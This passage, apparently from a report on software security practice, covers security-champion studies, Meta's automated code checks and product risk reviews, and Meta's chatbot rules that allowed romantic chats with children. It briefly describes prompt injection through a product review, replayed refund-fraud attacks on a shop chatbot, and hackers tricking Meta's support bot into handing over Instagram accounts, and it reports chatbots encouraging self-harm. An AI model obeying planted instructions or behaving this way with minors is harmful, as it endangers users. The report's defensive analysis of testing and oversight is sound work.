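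The number of teams that assessed threats rose from two to six. Product managers became notably more involved in four teams and somewhat more in another two. One team, which builds prototypes for other businesses, added a security section to the document it hands over with each prototype. *A Passion for Security* (Weir, Becker and Blair, 2021) reports on twelve aspects of security practice in the same trial and concludes that teams can improve notably without a specialist.

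These results are encouraging for five hours' work, but the ratings depend on what people happened to say. The interviewers didn't ask directly about threat assessment, to avoid prompting anyone. A team that already discussed threats informally might have scored 0 before the workshops, then scored higher afterwards because its members had learned a name for what they did. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers were judging workshops they had designed.

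Weir and colleagues say they have no evidence that the resulting products were more secure. They also couldn't check whether the teams' lists of threats were accurate or complete. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, students overlooked most threats even after doing far more work than a single session allows.

### Who has to be in the room

Managers' involvement in security rose by an average of 2.0 points in the four teams that had a product manager at the workshops, and by 2.3 in the four that didn't. The researchers had expected the workshops to work better with a product manager present. The result suggests that developers can benefit from the workshops even if their manager doesn't attend, but with four teams in each group, one unusual team could hide a real difference.

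Who led the sessions seemed to matter more. Teams gained an average of three points on each activity when line managers led the sessions, but only half a point when ordinary developers did. Only two teams had a developer in charge, so the difference could easily be chance. Weir and colleagues suggest that managers may be better trained at running meetings, and that they have more power to introduce new methods. If that power is the reason, it's a problem for champions, who are usually ordinary developers.

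The third session also shows which safeguards are easy to sell. Of the 50 selling points the participants came up with, most involved pleasing a paying customer and only two were about avoiding a disaster. One web company began to offer its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of security. This gives the product manager a reason to approve the work, but a client who chooses bronze may be saving money by leaving the website's users less protected. A selling point is harder to find when the victim isn't a customer, such as a woman whose photo a stranger edits with Grok.

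### How programmes fade

Weir, Becker and colleagues had earlier tried a similar package with three teams and gone back a year later. Their paper, *Interventions for Long Term Software Security*, concludes that the improvement lasts, but its evidence comes from only two of the teams.

One team still checked its software for outdated components with known flaws. It had also started a training scheme in which developers studied one common type of flaw each work cycle and looked for it in their own product. That scheme had lapsed because the team had no time to fix what the developers found.

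The same team had also invented an exercise in which one developer secretly added security flaws to see whether colleagues would catch them in review. It ended after people wrongly accused someone of being the saboteur over an honest mistake.

The second team, which trains students for technology jobs, did better. It had made threat assessment part of every new student's induction and added security to its code review form, so the work no longer depended on anyone remembering it. In the third team, only one of the original interviewees was still at the company, and the researchers got no reply when they asked for another interview. A champion can leave just as easily, and her team may then lose most of its security knowledge.

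In the 12 years of BSIMM data, many companies started a champions programme between one assessment and the next, and many others abandoned theirs entirely. The data doesn't record why, but lack of time is a likely reason. A champion's security work competes with features that have a deadline, as it did in the agile team whose training had no lasting effect. Cankurt recommends getting a senior executive to approve the time in advance and counting the work in performance reviews. Otherwise a champion who delays a launch may risk her own promotion, like the employees Ali and colleagues described.

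Giving a security champion more time would not give her authority. In Cankurt's sample job description, the champion reports to her usual engineering manager, who may also be responsible for the launch date. She can raise a concern, but someone else decides what to do about it, as OpenAI's testers found with the GPT-4o update. A champion therefore helps more when nobody has thought to run a test than when a manager overrules the result.

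Demonstrating attacks without offering practical help may also achieve little. Weir and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Türpe and others in which a consultant attacked a large project's software and then held a workshop for 37 of its members. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions.

### Champions for AI features

Champions can look only for attacks they know about. Cankurt's first-year programme has four workshops, on threat modelling, common web flaws, code review and handling reported vulnerabilities. A champion with this training would probably check whether the shoe shop's order lookup reveals other customers' addresses, because unauthorised access is a common web flaw. She might not think to plant an instruction in a product review for the chatbot to read. The shop could fill this gap by giving its champions a day to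 attack a test copy of the chatbot.

Some companies have created a similar role for the wider risks of AI. Microsoft, for example, has appointed "Responsible AI Champs" who advise their colleagues. Their effect on products is probably even harder to measure than that of security champions. People often disagree about what counts as a fairness failure, but they seldom disagree about whether a security failure, such as a stranger obtaining a refund, has occurred. Deng and colleagues found that controlled experiments are also rare in this area.

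### A trial with random starting dates

A large company could test whether champions work without denying one to any team. It would recruit a volunteer in every team, then draw lots to decide when each one starts. A third of the teams might get their champion immediately, a third after six months and the rest after a year. Most companies have to introduce champions in stages anyway, because they can't train everyone at the same time. The lottery prevents the keenest teams from going first, and the teams still waiting show what would have happened without a champion.

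Outside testers who don't know which teams had champions would spend the same number of days attacking each team's releases and count the serious flaws they find. This avoids penalising champions for reporting more flaws. The company should also record how many launches each team delayed or redesigned for security reasons, since a champion whose questions never change a release is unlikely to prevent much harm.

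If testers find an average of two serious flaws a year in the releases of each team without a champion, and champions prevent 30% of such flaws, a trial would need about 75 teams of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Testers would find about 150 flaws in the releases from teams without champions and 105 in those from teams with them. The trial would need more teams if flaws tend to cluster in a few products. A trial with eight teams, like the workshop study, would almost certainly miss the effect. Several of the firms in the BSIMM survey could pool their teams, but they would have to agree on what counts as a serious flaw and let outsiders see how many they had released.

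## Meta: checks built into the release process

A security champion can raise problems only when she has time to look for them, whereas a release gate stops a product from being released until somebody has done a required check and the product has passed. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has run two such checks on a very large scale. Programs examine every change to its code, and reviewers consider how a new product might harm people. The code checks became far more effective when Meta moved them to a different point in developers' work. Since 2025 the company has handed much of the product review to software and reduced its reviewers' power to delay a launch.

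### The same warnings in two places

Infer is a program that finds mistakes in code without running it. For example, it can warn that an app will crash if a certain value is missing. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company first used it. Infer ran once a night over the whole Facebook app for Android and produced a list of problems. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than one warning in five was false.

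The team then ran the same analysis on each change when a developer submitted it for code review, and Infer posted its warnings as comments on the change. Developers fixed more than 70% of those warnings.

They gave two reasons for the difference. A warning from the nightly list interrupted their current work, and they had to remember how other code worked before they could fix it, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the code in question. The warnings on the list also often reached the wrong person, since whoever wrote the faulty code might have changed teams or left the company.

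This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the two sets of bugs differed. The nightly list covered the whole app, including code long in use, while at code review Infer normally reported only problems the new change would introduce. It's easy to put off fixing an old bug that nobody has complained about. The gap is much too wide to be chance, but timing may not account for all of it.

| Tool and place | Who received the warnings | Share acted on |
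|---|---|---|
| Infer, nightly list | Developers chosen by the Infer team | Almost none |
| Infer, code review | The author of the change | Over 70% |
| Infer, errors between parts of a program that run at the same time | Mostly the author of the change | About 50% |
| Zoncolan, security flaws | Security engineers and authors of changes | About 80% |

Zoncolan, the security tool in the last row, checks whether text from an outsider can reach a sensitive part of the code. In one example, an attacker could type a specially written path into a field meant for a group member's ID, and submitting the form would delete a user's account.

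Facebook sorted Zoncolan's warnings by reliability. The most reliable kinds appeared directly on the developer's change. Less certain ones went to an on-call security engineer, who could block the change. The rest went onto a list for security engineers to review. In six months the company stopped 211 severe flaws at code review and found another 122 in code it had already accepted. Lists can therefore work if the people who receive them are employed to look for flaws.

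### Why abuse cases are harder to automate

Zoncolan's developers began with serious past security bugs at Facebook and asked how a program could have caught each one. That method needs a history of similar incidents, which a new AI feature doesn't have. Even on ordinary code, Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs, so more than half were found in other ways.

The shoe shop's address lookup has no faulty code, so a program like Infer would have nothing to flag. If a better tool warned that a man could use the lookup to find his former partner, the developer couldn't settle the matter in ten minutes, as she could with a missing value. She would have to judge how likely this was and how much an extra identity check would inconvenience honest customers, and she would probably need her manager's agreement. The share of warnings that developers acted on fell to about half for errors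 between parts of a program that run at the same time, even though those are definite errors, so it could well be lower for abuse cases.

The shop could still put some adversarial tests into code review. Whenever a developer changed the chatbot's instructions or gave it a new tool, a program could replay every attack that had worked before, including 150 attempts at the false refund story. Facebook aimed to finish Infer's checks in 15 to 20 minutes, and the shop could meet a similar limit by running many conversations at once. This would catch old attacks that had started working again. To catch new ones, the shop could require a person to review any change that gives the chatbot more data or more power. In the code-review experiments, reviewers noticed many more security problems when they were simply asked to look for them.

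### The review before launch

Meta's product reviews grew out of its disputes with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In 2012 the company settled with the FTC over its handling of personal information. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5bn for violating that settlement and accepted stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039, as Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* recounts. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* says that the company has spent more than $8bn on its privacy programme since 2019 and that over 3,000 people work mainly on privacy.

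Reviewers also asked whether a new feature could harm children or spread false or toxic material. Product teams could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

That changed in early 2025. Kalley Huang reported in *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams' Sway Over Product Releases* that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches, and that product teams would have the final say on which privacy risks were acceptable. Executives had complained that the reviews slowed them down. Meta would also reassess decisions it had made on privacy grounds, according to Social Media Today.

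In May, NPR obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. As Allyn and Bond (2025) explain in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision would list the risks and requirements, and the team itself would confirm that it had met the requirements before launching. Human review would no longer be the default, but a team could still ask for it, for example if a project involved new risks.

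Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and more harm as a result. A current employee close to the reviews said, "We provide the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

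Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, gave the plan qualified support, saying that people can only do so much in a given time but that automated systems also need human checks.

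### How a risky product could be labelled low-risk

Meta's reply and the documents can both be accurate if nine in ten product changes are harmless, which is plausible at a company that changes its products constantly. The system still has to identify the harmful changes, and a questionnaire is a weak tool for this because the people who fill it in may not have thought of how a feature could be abused. If a form asked the shoe shop's developers whether their chatbot gives personal data to third parties, they could honestly answer that it gives addresses only to customers.

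An audit can measure such mistakes but will prevent few of them. Suppose Meta reviews 30,000 changes a year, automates 27,000 of the reviews and wrongly approves 1% of those, or 270. (These figures are invented, though Meta does conduct tens of thousands of reviews a year.) Auditors who recheck one automated decision in 50 would examine 540 and expect to find about five mistakes. They could then improve the system, but the other 265 or so changes would reach the public unless somebody else caught them.

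Human reviewers with thousands of forms to read would make mistakes too, and the old process may have been worse than its defenders remember. But Facebook divided the work more safely when it checked code with Zoncolan. Security staff decided which kinds of warning the program could handle alone, and uncertain cases went to a specialist, whereas under the 2025 plan the product team decided whether its project needed a specialist.

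Meta made an exception for the European Union, where decisions about products and user data would stay with its headquarters in Ireland. The EU has stricter rules on assessing such risks. The exception suggests that a legal duty can keep human reviewers in place, although NPR's account doesn't give Meta's reason for it.

### Since the automation

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) gives no total, but Radical Compliance puts it at more than 100. Michel Protti, who runs the review programme, told staff that moving from manual reviews to a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance found this believable, because Meta had hired very quickly in the early 2020s and a company with mature procedures may need fewer people to run them.

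*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) describes the system as of March. AI fills in forms, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code while a product is still in development. In most cases it makes a first pass and experts check its work, which sounds like more human involvement than the "instant decision" in the 2025 documents. Protti also writes that the aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He claims better results but gives no figures for how many risks the old or new process missed.

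The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on how people will use a product. That may be too sweeping, because a current model could suggest the example of the former partner at the shoe shop if asked for ways to abuse the lookup. It would be less useful if the company asked it only to match a proposal against a library of existing rules.

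In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts and broke into about 20,000, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. (The 90% refers to checking posts and advertisements, which is a separate process.) A risk review should anticipate this kind of abuse. There's no public evidence that automated review approved the bot, but the abuse case can be described in one sentence, and a tester could have tried it before launch by asking for access to a colleague's account.

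### Rules that allowed romantic chats with children

Even thorough human reviewers can approve something harmful. In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on how the company's chatbots could behave. Global News carries the full report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", write false medical information and help a user argue that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

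Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He acknowledged the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters questioned, and it would not release the new version.

A drafting error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The rules forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had considered what a chatbot could say to a child and written down a limit.

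Safety staff had objected to related plans before the chatbots came out in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy wrote that letting adults create under-18 AI characters for romance was neither advisable nor defensible. Meta's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block it. According to a summary of a February meeting, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision.

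Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. Stone pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The safety staff apparently agreed with him on the second point. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, so his views come from other people's accounts. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal still found sexualised underage characters among Meta's chatbots, so even a rule that Zuckerberg and the safety staff both supported had not kept them out.

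Managers clearly overruled a recommendation when they refused parental controls. The content rules are a different problem, which none of the five meanings of "skipped" quite covers. Staff and contractors used these rules to decide which behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. If a tester had posed as a 14-year-old and received a romantic reply, the tester could have checked the rules and recorded a pass. More testing against the same rules would not have flagged such replies as failures.

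By contrast, Common Sense Media (2025), an outside group that rates media and technology for families, tested Meta AI that same month against different standards and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. It found that the chatbots encouraged self-harm and other dangerous activities and ignored requests for support.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised Meta in a letter for not changing the rules until the press exposed them. Markey had already written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, before Meta released the companions. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version.

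### Verdicts and settlements so far

Meta lost or settled several very large cases in 2026:

- In the spring, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in separate trials. The Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, according to NYU CCS's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). The centre's co-director supplied evidence for the state in New Mexico.
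- A judge was then to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance in New Mexico, Fortune (2026) reported. By early August the state had won what Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) called a huge ruling.
- On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17bn and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). With a separate agreement in Texas, the total could reach about $18bn, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).
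- In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25bn for lying to the public about data privacy, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reported.

These cases are mainly about social media and privacy, so they don't show what the chatbot rules will cost Meta. New Mexico sued in 2023, before the AI companions existed, although the state later used the chatbot documents in its case. Still, $17bn and $25bn together equal about a quarter of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5bn. A manager who assumed in 2024 that the company would bear little of the cost of harm to children should now assume it will bear much more.

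In November a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that his court, rather than the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the company's settlement with the agency, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If the judge agrees, the FTC, which pushed Meta into stricter reviews, could lose some of its influence over how the company conducts them.

### What a release gate needs

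A release gate needs to come at a point where developers can't avoid it and can still make changes easily. Meta's automated review may be better than the old one in this respect, because it scans proposals and code before the product is finished.

The people who run release checks also need authority to stop a launch. At Facebook, a security engineer who blocked a code change might delay a colleague by an afternoon, and few executives would hear about it. Anyone who blocks a chatbot launch loses the company weeks of growth and can expect an argument with senior managers. Since early 2025, Meta's product teams have had the final say in such arguments over privacy risks.

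The criteria have to come from people who don't want the product to ship. Approval from several departments is not enough. Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist all approved the chatbot rules, but they all worked for a chief executive who reportedly wanted looser ones. A law or an app store can set the criteria from outside. A company can also commit to criteria before it has a particular product to defend, as OpenAI did when it made deception grounds for blocking a launch.

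People who set criteria but aren't responsible for sales have little reason to consider what users lose from a delay, and they could easily block harmless products. Meta could let a senior executive overrule them if the executive signs a written explanation. The independent auditors required by the 2019 settlement could then compare those explanations with what happened after each launch.
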